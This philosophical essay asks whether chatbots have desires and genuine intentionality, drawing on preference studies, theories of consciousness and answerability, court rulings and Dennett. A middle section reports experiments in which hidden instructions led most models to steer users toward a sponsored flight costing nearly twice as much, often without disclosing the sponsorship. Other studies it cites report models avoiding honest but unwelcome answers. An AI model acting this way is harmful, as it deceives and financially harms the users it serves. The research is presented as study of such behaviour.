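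The first two replies are reasonable, and the first is enough to cast doubt on any strict link between desire and pleasure. The third is much weaker. Someone who is sure that wanting requires pleasure, and fairly sure that a chatbot feels none, has as much reason to give up the claim that it wants things as to accept that it feels pleasure. Each round of bootstrapping also depends on the original observation, so it can't make the conclusion more secure than that observation.

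Cappelen and Dever also consider the objection that a chatbot's goals belong to the people who trained it. They reply that a goal caused by training is no less real. Parents instil interests in their children that can still become the children's own. They add that a chatbot can choose goals. If ChatGPT is given a chess position and asked to decide whether to play to win or to lose, it can pick one and play accordingly. A critic will say that it chose only because someone asked it to. Cappelen and Dever answer that few people have a further interest that explains each of their interests, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine.

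The comparison with children shows that a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is, but this doesn't mean the chatbot has made the goal its own. A child who learned to love football from her father may keep playing after he loses interest, or give it up because she prefers swimming. For the comparison to help, a chatbot's goals would need some similar independence from the people who instilled them.

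### Did ChatGPT really "answer"?

The most common complaint about the Hog Argument is that its first step assumes what is in dispute. Anyone who doubts that chatbots have minds will also doubt that they understand questions. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that evidence can be too close to the conclusion to persuade a doubter. For example, someone arguing that the Loch Ness monster exists could offer reports of sightings but could not start by assuming the sightings were genuine. But they think no starting point would persuade everyone, and theirs is a judgement people readily make when they have no theory to defend. Economists and sociologists also begin with what people believe and want, without examining anyone's brain.

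They offer linguistic evidence that people mean this judgement literally. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry with her will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry. But if she says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London, and the friend asks whether ChatGPT can tell people things, she will say yes and describe the directions.

That is good evidence that she isn't speaking figuratively, but it doesn't show that she is attributing an intention. A passenger who says that the departure board told her to go to platform four wouldn't take that back either, and she doesn't suppose that the board intended to help. "Tell" and "answer" have an undemanding sense, in which a thing answers a question if it supplies the information requested. The chatbot obviously answers her in that sense, but answering in that sense doesn't require an intention. If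 "answer" is used in a more demanding sense that does require one, it is no longer obvious that the chatbot answers her.

Cappelen and Dever can fairly reply that a departure board handles one kind of question, while a chatbot handles follow-up questions, objections and changes of plan. This flexibility is real evidence. Much the same evidence persuades Frankish that chatbots have beliefs, but he attributes only one desire to them, so the features that the Hog Argument groups together do not obviously have to occur together. Looking at what chatbots choose is a better way to settle whether they have particular desires.

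### Do a model's preferences survive a change of subject?

If a chatbot wants something, it should tend to choose it when the question is worded differently or comes up in the course of another task. A large study by Mazeika and colleagues seemed to show that models do. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, asked which outcome each preferred, and used the choices to calculate a score, or utility, for each outcome. In models of this kind, an outcome A has an average utility μ_A and some random variation σ_A, and the probability of choosing A over B is

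P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of zero into a probability of one half and a large positive difference into a probability close to 1. The scores fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and they changed little when the researchers reworded or translated the questions.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such preferences also stay the same when the task changes. They gave five models the same pairs of options either alone or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected over 1.2 million choices. In one experiment the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better vibes or a higher life expectancy. The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of comparisons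 between two tasks. The researchers also tried paraphrases on one model, and these had a significant effect in only 10 per cent of tests.

In a second experiment, the models chose among 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and changes to the model itself. The overall order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, so a model that put saving a life above receiving money in an essay generally did so in a Reddit post too. But 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of tasks. The exchange rate between two outcomes, which is the ratio of their utilities, varied much more. For the typical pair, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing a death in six of seven world regions in school essays, but in none when there was no writing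 task.

These shifts count against treating a model's utilities as fixed quantities. They are weaker evidence that it has no preferences, because a person might also argue for different things in a school essay and a Reddit post without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it takes its user to expect. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats inconsistent choices as a sign that one model contains several rankings rather than as noise. Having several rankings isn't odd if each suits a purpose. A shopper may put comfort first when she buys shoes for a marathon and appearance first when she buys them for a wedding.

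The evidence of stability is better for everyday recommendations. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang and Diggans (2026) had nine openly available models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices stabilized quickly when the researchers repeated the questions, and remained stable when the wording or the order of the options changed. But the models agreed very little with one another. A shopper who switches to another chatbot may therefore get different advice more often than one who rephrases her question. This disagreement is a problem for the claim that all chatbots want only to play the chat game, because that one desire can't explain why equally competent players differ so consistently.

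A system's stated preferences may also differ from its behaviour. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative. They favoured tasks that called for the sort of text they produce when left to write freely, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Tagliabue (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, found that models' stated preferences correlated with their choices in a virtual environment, more clearly in some models than in others. Small changes to the set-up altered the responses.

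If a desire is a disposition to act, these results are good evidence that some models have simple desires. They are much weaker evidence about pleasure, because a model can avoid alphabetising without finding it boring. Wang and colleagues add that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences, such as the one for free writing. If so, nobody deliberately gave the models those preferences, although training may still have produced them as a side effect.

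### The flight that cost twice as much

A more practical test of what a chatbot is disposed to do is to set the user's interests against someone else's. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. Hidden instructions from the site encouraged but did not require the assistant to favour airlines that paid the site commission. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

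Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average the models recommended it to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. When a user asked to book a cheaper airline by name, many models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and about 65 per cent of the time they did so without mentioning the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves.

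Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, with broadly similar results. A second language model judged which flight each answer recommended, and they found that the exact rates depend on which model is the judge. On the same 1,000 answers, three different judges put the sponsored share at 47, 65 and 71 per cent.

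The tests used simulated booking sites, and OpenAI says it keeps advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers. The tests also predate the leading chatbots of late 2026. They show what a company could get a model to do with a few sentences of instruction, and how much models differ in how readily they follow such instructions.

### Whose purpose does a sponsored recommendation serve?

A hotel leaflet has the purpose of filling rooms, although the leaflet itself doesn't want guests. A sponsored recommendation can have a purpose in the same way. The airline pays for customers, the booking company writes instructions to earn its commission, and the model turns those instructions into friendly advice. The user also gives the recommendation a purpose by asking for help finding a good flight, and the sponsored answer may defeat that purpose.

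If the model itself wanted the site to make money, its recommendations should depend on how much the site would earn. Maier and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 by varying the commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. The model responded to whether the user could afford the flight and hardly at all to the site's profit. It behaved like a shop assistant who has been told to push certain brands but doesn't know what the shop earns from them. Wu and colleagues likewise found that most models responded more consistently to the user's interests than to the commission.

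A leaflet always advertises the hotel, whereas Claude 4.5 Opus usually recommended the cheaper flight. This restraint may reflect a concern for the user that the model acquired in training, or just a disposition that its developer, Anthropic, wanted it to have. Both explanations could be true, as Cappelen and Dever's comparison with children suggests. But training can also give a model a seller's purpose. *TourMart* (2026), a study of travel assistants, points out that booking sites commonly judge a message by whether the traveller goes on to book. By that measure, steering her towards an unsuitable hotel with a high commission counts as much as finding her a better one. A model trained on such results could become disposed to steer customers without being told to.

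### Does obedience rule out wanting?

Users can often undo the steering with one sentence. Maier and colleagues added four different requests to the user's message and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
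| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

A system that is easily redirected may still have wants of its own. The last two requests tell the model which flight to choose, so the results show only that it follows a clear rule. The model could have a stable desire to do what people ask, and recommend different flights because different people ask for different things. The request for an independent adviser is more informative because it changes whose side the model should take without telling it which flight to choose. That request more than halved the sponsored recommendations, but many remained, and two of the open models hardly changed.

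A chatbot's resistance to redirection isn't a reliable sign that it wants something, either. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, sometimes in over 90 per cent of trials. It would be strange to conclude that they had a firm desire to sell expensive tickets, since they may simply have reacted to further mention of the company and its customers. Rewording the site's original instructions, by contrast, made no significant difference to the models' recommendations.

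A short request from the user removed nearly all sign that most of these models wanted to sell the sponsored flight, which is strong evidence that they had no settled desire to sell it. They may still have a general desire to be helpful or to follow instructions, since complying with the request would satisfy that desire. But such a desire fits almost any behaviour, so attributing it to the models lets us predict little that we couldn't already predict from the design stance.

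The traveller's desire to catch her train shows in more than one choice. If the bridge is closed she looks for a ferry, and if a friend suggests lunch she says she has no time. In the flight experiments each model gave a single recommendation, with no obstacle to get round and no chance to try again. Researchers could learn more by testing an assistant that manages a whole journey. They could close off the obvious route, distract the assistant with other requests, and see whether it keeps finding ways to get her to the station by five.

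## Does genuine aboutness require consciousness or being answerable for what one says?

Even if an assistant passed that test and found a way to the station however often researchers closed the road, some philosophers would deny that its internal states are about the station in the way the traveller's desire is. They hold that causal connections, a history of training and flexible behaviour are not enough for intrinsic intentionality. Some think a system also needs consciousness. Others think it must be answerable, meaning that people can properly ask it to justify, correct or stand by what it has said.

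A mistake is a good test of both proposals. A chatbot tells a walker to turn left at the bridge when the station is to the right, and she misses her train. When she complains, it apologises and gives her the correct route. A human guide who gave her the same wrong directions would have been mistaken about where the station is and would owe her an apology.

### Must a thought be able to become conscious?

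Searle argued that running a program is not enough for intentionality. According to his connection principle, a state is about something only if it is conscious or is a disposition to produce conscious states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) sets out his argument, which starts from the fact that people always represent a thing in some particular way. A shopper may want the cheapest shoe on the list without wanting the blue shoe with the roomy toe, even if they are the same shoe. Searle calls the way she represents the shoe the aspectual shape of her desire. He argues that only consciousness can determine this shape, because no unconscious fact about her brain, behaviour or surroundings can.

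Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle has built consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape. The shoe example supports him. If another shoe drops to $79, a shopper who wanted the cheapest shoe will switch to it, but a shopper who wanted the blue one won't. A chatbot can likewise change its recommendation for the first request and not the second, whether or not it is conscious. Searle therefore needs a reason to believe that aspectual shapes can differ in ways that would never affect what a system does.

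Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore doubt that anyone can say what makes a state potentially conscious. If a state qualifies whenever surgeons could in principle rewire the brain to make it conscious, Searle's principle excludes almost nothing. If the requirement is stricter, Searle has to explain why every state that is about something meets it.

### Rabbits and addition

Other philosophers have turned Searle's idea into a research programme on "phenomenal intentionality", their term for aboutness that consists in conscious experience. Most of them hold that all other aboutness derives at least partly from it. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue from what experience is like. When someone sees a red pen on a table, her experience already presents a pen in a certain place, rather than a red sensation that she then interprets. They argue that thinking also has its own experiential character. "Visiting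 relatives can be boring" may be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. A reader who switches between the two meanings hears the same words in her head, but Horgan and Tienson say she will notice a change in her experience.

The programme's most ambitious argument is that only experience can make content determinate. W. V. Quine pointed out that whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts. A Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth could not tell which of these a person had in mind when she said "rabbit". Saul Kripke invented an operation, "quus", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, her answers fit both operations. Yet people do think about rabbits and do mean addition, so something other than causes and functions must determine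 what they think and mean. Defenders of the programme say it is the experience of thinking these thoughts.

The imaginary "wide shoe" state W had the same problem, because its history fitted both width and reputation. Woodward, who defends the programme, thinks such problems are only symptoms of a deeper one, which is that causal relations by themselves cannot make anything be about anything.

The argument identifies the problem better than it solves it. It requires a difference in experience between thinking of rabbits and thinking of undetached rabbit parts, and many people find no such difference when they look for one. Robert Wilson tried a simpler case, the thought that George Bush was president. The first time, he noticed images and sounds from a televised speech. After a short break, he had the same thought again and noticed nothing distinctive.

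Addition is an even harder case. Kripke considered whether meaning "plus" might be a special kind of experience and rejected the idea, because no one can work out from a feeling what answer to give for numbers she has never added. The Encyclopedia also notes a serious drawback of the argument. If experience determines content and the physical facts don't, then experience must be something over and above the physical facts. Adam Pautz, who also holds that consciousness comes first, objects to the argument partly for this reason.

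Angela Mendelovici agrees that the experience of thinking contains too little to determine most of what people take themselves to think. She concludes that thoughts do not, strictly speaking, have those rich contents, although other states of the person represent those contents derivatively. Her view is consistent, but it gives up the claim that made the argument from determinacy attractive, that people obviously think about rabbits.

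Experience alone cannot determine which station a thought is about. Two commuters in identical towns could have the same experiences all their lives, yet each would think about her own station. Some defenders of the view that aboutness depends on consciousness reply that the two thoughts have the same content and that the surroundings only affect which station makes it true. Others give each thought two contents, one determined by experience and one that also depends on the surroundings. Either way, a conscious commuter needs something outside her experience to connect her thought with a particular station, much as a chatbot needs GPS coordinates.

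### Beliefs during sleep and cells that detect edges

A commuter who is asleep still believes that her station is north of the river. Searle's account handles this case fairly well, because she would consciously think so if someone woke her and asked. It does less well with a man who sincerely thinks that women are as capable as men but keeps treating their work as inferior. People naturally say that he has a sexist belief, though his conscious thoughts all contradict it. Galen Strawson and Mendelovici go further than Searle and say that even the sleeping commuter's belief has no content, and that she is only disposed to have thoughts that do.

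Early visual processing is a more serious test. Neuroscientists explain what people see partly by what cells in the visual cortex represent, such as edges, but these cells alone never produce a conscious thought about edges. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the consciousness-first theory a nonstarter because so much intentionality is unconscious and also needs explaining.

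Searle denies that the cells represent anything. Mendelovici accepts everything neuroscientists report about how the cells behave, and agrees it can be useful to treat them as if they represented edges, but she doesn't think they literally do. David Bourget suggests that some unconscious states may be experiences the person is unaware of. He also argues that low-level systems of this kind get their content from the organism they belong to, since they don't seem to represent anything when taken out of it.

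Uriah Kriegel replies that an unconscious state has a certain content if an ideal interpreter would ascribe that content to it. Such an interpreter would be perfectly rational, have conscious thoughts of her own and know every fact except those about derived content. She might well decide that a pattern in the model trained on random walks through Manhattan represents a particular street corner. The pattern would then have real but derived content. It is less clear what she would decide about W, because if the facts she knows fit both width and reputation, being ideal doesn't help her choose between them.

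The cells and the corner patterns are hard to separate. Both carry information that the rest of the system uses, and errors in either can explain why the system goes wrong. If the cells literally represent edges without being conscious, the model's patterns may represent corners in the same way. If neither literally represents anything, the same explanations still work, and it is hard to say what "literally" adds. The case that all aboutness requires consciousness is therefore weak. Consciousness may still be necessary for the walker's kind of thought about the station, in which the place is present to her in memory or imagination.

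### Taking on a commitment

In 1979 John Haugeland complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". He later argued that genuine aboutness requires commitment to a standard. A chess player who sees what looks like a rook moving diagonally can't just accept it, because rooks don't move that way. She has to look again, accuse her opponent of cheating or stop treating the game as chess. Haugeland thought her perception is about a rook only because she insists on such standards and takes responsibility for upholding them.

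Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), gave the idea a social form. Someone who says that the station is north of the bridge commits herself to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that the bridge is south of the station. She can't consistently add that the station is on the south bank. Others may pass on her claim and refer doubters back to her, and if they challenge her, she owes them a reason or a retraction. Brandom compares this to keeping score, because each speaker keeps track of what the others are committed to and what they are entitled to say.

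A parrot that squawks "red" at red things has no place in this practice, since it can't infer that they are coloured. Chatbots draw such inferences easily and produce reasons when challenged. But in *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom's principles to argue that they still undertake no commitments. In his view, only people decide whether a chatbot's output is correct, only they are accountable for it, and it counts as a claim only if they treat it as one. Being committed means having a position among others who can challenge and sanction you, and he says that no improvement in a model's behaviour could put it in that position. He leaves open whether future institutions might.

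That last possibility creates a difficulty. One country might pass a law that makes chatbots answerable for their statements, with a fund to pay for their mistakes, while its neighbour does not. If the same model gave the same directions in both countries, it would be reasonable to say that it makes commitments only in the first, but very strange to say that its internal states are about bridges only there. And if people's treatment of the model could give it aboutness, that aboutness would look more derived than original.

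Brandom could reply with his view that original intentionality belongs to the whole community and not to any member. But then a chatbot and a walker differ in their roles within the community, and the question of which has intentionality of its own no longer arises in its usual form.

### Between a map and a speaker

Tortoreto (2026), in *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots have derived intentionality, as words on a page and symbols on a map do, but that theirs is dynamic rather than static. A language model produces new sentences to suit new circumstances, as when it composes a route without steps for someone with a pram. In his view, having original intentionality means being a subject who can be held answerable for its commitments, and a model operates with meanings that it doesn't own. He reads training on human feedback as calibration to norms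 that reside with people.

Tortoreto thinks a model lacks genuine aboutness because it can't be answerable for what it says, not because it lacks consciousness or biology. He compares the model with a person's implicit beliefs. Both are spread over many connections, came from statistical learning and are hard for anyone to inspect. The remaining difference, he says, is that the person can be answerable. He attributes this difference to the model's present architecture, so a differently built system might one day qualify. Fenoglio thinks that no change to the system itself could be enough.

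The new category is useful because it explains why comparing a chatbot to a road sign leaves so much out, without crediting the chatbot with everything a speaker has. But the comparison with implicit beliefs also counts against Tortoreto. Someone may avoid certain streets because she unconsciously associates them with danger. Her association is about those streets even if she never discovers it and nobody asks her to justify it. Answerability explains why a friend could fairly criticise her for the association, but not why it is about those streets rather than others.

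### Choosing left and sampling "left"

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible because they make no commitments and have no intrinsic intentionality. Part of his case concerns how a model produces a word. The network gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

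The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. If the only candidates are "left", which scores 2, and "right", which scores 1, the model writes "left" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. Two walkers who type the same question at the same bridge might therefore get opposite directions. Keshet says that neither direction is a choice. A person who chooses a route weighs reasons and treats the decision as her own, while the model draws from a distribution.

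Keshet is right that randomness is not choice, but his conclusion does not depend on the sampling. Engineers can switch it off, so that the model always writes the word with the highest score, and he would still not regard the model as choosing. Whether it chooses depends on whether the processing that produced the scores amounted to weighing reasons, and the formula does not show this. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model's turns depended on patterns for the taxi's corner and for the direction of its destination, so the turns were not merely random, though this processing was not deliberation.

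Keshet also states that models are not sampled during training. This is true of pretraining but not of training on human feedback, which uses the model's own answers.

Keshet's contrast between a person and a thermometer is more important. He says that someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning. On this view, a chatbot that gives a walker wrong directions would also be malfunctioning rather than mistaken.

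This confuses malfunctioning with giving a false reading. A thermometer in direct sunlight may work perfectly and still give a false reading of the air temperature. Likewise, a chatbot that relies on an out-of-date map can do exactly what its makers intended and still give a walker false directions. Keshet could reply that the directions are false only for the people who read them, whereas the person's thought is meaningful to the person herself. But that reply restates the claim that a model has no intentionality of its own, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

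### Can anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue for a narrower claim, that a system can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement. Later training for correctness may enable a model to meet the first, but the model still fails the second, because assertion is a social practice whose rules people enforce on one another.

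A low rating during training changes a model's behaviour, but that doesn't make it a sanction, just as a piano tuner corrects a flat string without punishing it. Butlin and Viebahn hold that nothing is good or bad for a language model, so it has nothing to lose from a low rating.

Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT wants to answer questions and that people can thwart this, for instance by deleting the model or training it on misinformation. They add that the model doesn't have to notice, just as a person's life can go worse because a project of hers fails after her death. This reply depends on chatbots having goals of the relevant kind, and the flight-booking experiments gave little evidence of goals that persist after a short request from the user to drop them. Even if deletion would harm a chatbot, the walker who missed her train can't delete it.

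Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find weighty considerations both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. They propose calling chatbots "proto-assertors", a category between things that assert and things that don't. This category fits the walker's case well, because she trusted the chatbot when it told her the station was to the left, as she would have trusted a guide, but she can't hold it answerable for what it said, as she could a guide.

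The chatbot's directions may still have meant something. Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement can be met without the second, so a sentence might have the function of describing the route even if nobody asserted it.

### Who answers for the missed train?

When the chatbot apologises and corrects the route, it does some of what an answerable speaker does, withdrawing the false statement and replacing it with a true one. The correction is useful if the user can still catch a later train. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* (2025) that the chatbot is still not taking responsibility. They compare such apologies to the recorded ones that callers hear while on hold with a bank. In one exchange from 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer some days earlier had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to make things right, before it had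 any information about the question.

One way to test whether a chatbot's apology responds to an error is to complain about a direction that was correct. A guide who knows the town will say that the station really is to the right. A chatbot that apologises as readily as it would for a wrong direction is responding only to the complaint. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that better systems might refuse to apologise when they had made no mistake, or apologise more for graver mistakes. Such apologies would tell users something about what went wrong. But a serious apology also commits the speaker to making amends and not repeating the mistake. The walker's chatbot can't buy her another ticket unless a company lets it spend company money, and its correction may not reach the next person who asks.

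Courts have begun to decide who is answerable for what a chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a traveller booked flights after the airline's chatbot wrongly indicated that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. According to another page on the airline's website, the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the misinformation, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as one of negligent misrepresentation. The traveller received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, according to Business Law Today.

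In May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result in a case about a beauty company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The court allowed an appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) adds that a 2025 California law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the other side was partly at fault.

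Both companies were responsible for statements about their own business on their own websites. The walker would have a harder case against the provider of a general chatbot, because the provider might point to its warnings and ask why she ignored the street signs. If anyone owes her an explanation or a new ticket, it is the company that runs the service or the one that supplied the map, not the model.

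The rulings don't show that the chatbots meant nothing. An airline also pays for a false statement by a check-in clerk, who does mean something by it. If anything, the Canadian decision implies that the chatbot's words had content, since words without content could not have misrepresented the fare.

Legal liability may also leave out the commitment a speaker makes to a particular listener. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that the commitments people make in speech are directed from one speaker to another. Many philosophers treat a chatbot's owner as the one who is really committed, but nobody at the company spoke to the walker or knew she was going to the station. The company can compensate her, but it didn't commit itself to her as a guide would by telling her face to face to turn left.

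### Babies and dogs

A one-year-old who watches a ball roll under the sofa will look for it there. If her father has secretly moved the ball, she is wrong about where it is, even though nobody can properly ask her to justify her belief and she has made no commitments to anyone. A dog can make the same mistake, although, as Magnus and colleagues remark, it can't apologise. Cappelen and Dever point out that small children's odd behaviour doesn't show they have no thoughts, and the same is true of their lack of social standing.

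Haugeland and Brandom accepted some of the consequences. Both distinguished what animals have from thought that involves standards and reasons, and Haugeland called the animal kind "ersatz". A defender can add that parents treat a baby as a future speaker and gradually start to hold her to what she says. That is how children become answerable, but it can't explain why a baby's search under the sofa is already about the ball she is looking for, since an orphaned puppy with no one to train it would look there too.

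Consciousness accounts handle babies and dogs better, because both presumably have experiences. The two proposals also give different results for an airline such as Air Canada, which can make promises and has to answer for what it says, though few people think it has experiences beyond those of its staff. If being answerable were what gives a thinker thoughts of its own, the airline would have a better claim to them than a dog.

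Answerability is therefore a much better requirement for assertion than for aboutness. It explains what the walker is missing when she complains to a chatbot and why she should complain to a company instead, but it gives her no reason to deny that something in the model represented the station as on the left.

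## Is human intentionality derived too?

In 1987 Daniel Dennett was willing to grant Searle that a machine's intentionality derives from the people who make and use it, but he argued that human intentionality is derived too, from natural selection. On this view, even a walker's thoughts about the station have derived intentionality, though comparisons with a chatbot usually assume that it is intrinsic. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, calls Dennett's strategy surprising, because people who think that computers could have minds usually deny that a computer's intentionality is derived.

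Dennett began with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things only because people wrote it and consult it. Suppose engineers put the text into a computer and turned the index into a program that answers typed questions. Most people would say that the program was still a tool, even though a naive user might mistake it for a person, and that its answers were about Lisbon or leopards only because of how people used it. A chatbot that helps a shopper find a wide shoe is similar, though far more capable.

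Dennett thought this picture had persuaded many philosophers that no artifact could have intentionality like their own. He pointed out that it isn't really an argument, and he used two more stories to show what it implies.

### A drinks machine in Panama

A drinks machine in the United States accepts quarters. When someone inserts one, the machine goes into an internal state that Dennett calls Q and releases a can. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and it sometimes rejects a real quarter. People call these results errors because the machine's makers and owners want it to detect quarters. Nothing in the mechanism makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and certain discs.

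Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama without changing its mechanism. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck quarter-balboas for Panama from the same metal stock as quarters, and a standard machine can't tell the two coins apart. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it detects quarter-balboas, its internal state now means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and accepting an American quarter is now an error. If the machine arrived by mistake, the state means nothing until someone puts the machine to use.

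A simple shopping program could change in the same way. In American sizes, a D width is wide for women's shoes and ordinary for men's. A program that flags every D shoe would mark wide shoes in a women's shop and ordinary ones in a men's shop, with no change to its code.

Few philosophers would object to any of this. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, says he chose a very simple device so that nobody would argue about what to say of it. He then challenges anyone who thinks people are different to identify the feature of a human mind that makes other principles apply.

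Dennett's parallel case is a man called Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Jones is then taken to a planet like Earth, except that it has schmorses, which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. When he sees a schmorse, he may be mistaking it for a horse or correctly recognising a schmorse for the first time. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about what he is thinking, however hard it is to discover. Dennett holds that Jones's thought, like the drinks machine's state, gets its content from what it is for, and that there is no deeper fact.

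### The robot that guards a sleeper

Dennett's other story is about someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until then only by hibernating in a refrigerated capsule. The capsule will need power and protection until 2401, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to look after it. A fixed installation couldn't move out of the way if someone built a motorway through its site. The sleeper therefore builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger.

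Because its owner is asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It may compete or ally with robots protecting other sleepers. It may spend a century on a project its owner would have hated, and another robot may persuade it to abandon its mission. Yet anyone who believes that artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that all the aboutness of its plans and perceptions comes from the sleeper.

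Dennett then points out that the biologist Richard Dawkins describes animals in much the same way, as survival machines that natural selection designed to preserve genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived from its owner's purposes, human intentionality must be derived from whatever natural selection designed people to do. In a passage that Nanay quotes, Dennett says that the aboutness of a shopping list in someone's head is no more intrinsic than that of a written one.

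Someone convinced by the story's likeness between people and the robot could just as well conclude that the robot has original intentionality, instead of concluding that people lack it. Suppose that in 2250 the robot sees a flood coming and climbs a hill. Its owner never thought about that flood, so it is hard to see how the robot's thought about it could derive from the owner's.

Fred Dretske told Dennett that people could build a machine that acquired original intentionality by learning, but not one that had it when it was created. Dennett borrowed Jerry Fodor's objection that this view needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be wrong, and that nothing marks such a line. A language model's training does have a clear end, when engineers stop adjusting its weights.

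Dennett also replied that if learning can give states content in one lifetime, natural selection can do so over many generations. This is a good reply to Dretske, who doubted that there could be innate beliefs. But it doesn't support Dennett's claim that human content is derived, because it treats selection as another way for a creature to acquire content of its own.

### Can natural selection lend a meaning?

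In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa identify four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, because it is odd to say that people have only derived intentionality if it is no different from the original kind.

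In a comment on the blog post *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), Adams says that Dennett blurs two meanings of "derived". Every mind is causally derived, because some process produced it. A symbol's content is semantically derived only if a thinker gave the symbol that meaning, as an engineer does with a road sign. Evolution produced the frog's response to flies, but nobody in that process meant anything by it. Adams adds that he and Aizawa are not theists, so they think nobody was there to give the first mind on Earth its content.

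Dennett had recognized that genes can't think, so calling them selfish is a figure of speech, and he admitted it was an embarrassment to derive real intentionality from the as-if kind. He answered that natural selection responds to reasons without representing them. Hearts, for example, survived because they pump blood, not because they beat in an attractive rhythm. He concluded that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does.

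Dennett thought this also explained where derivation ends. According to the blog post, John Haugeland compared derived intentionality to the image in a photocopy, which must ultimately come from something that isn't a photocopy. For Dennett, the chain of derivation ends in a process that represents nothing.

But a photocopy shows a face because the original did, whereas natural selection had no thought about flies for the frog to copy. Dennett replies that selection differs from human engineers only in degree, since some engineers are creatures of habit who adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them. Their foresight may differ only in degree, but even an unimaginative designer of a coin slot has coins in mind, and Dennett himself says that selection represents nothing. Adams and Aizawa are therefore right that a thought can be a product of evolution without getting its content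 from another thinker.

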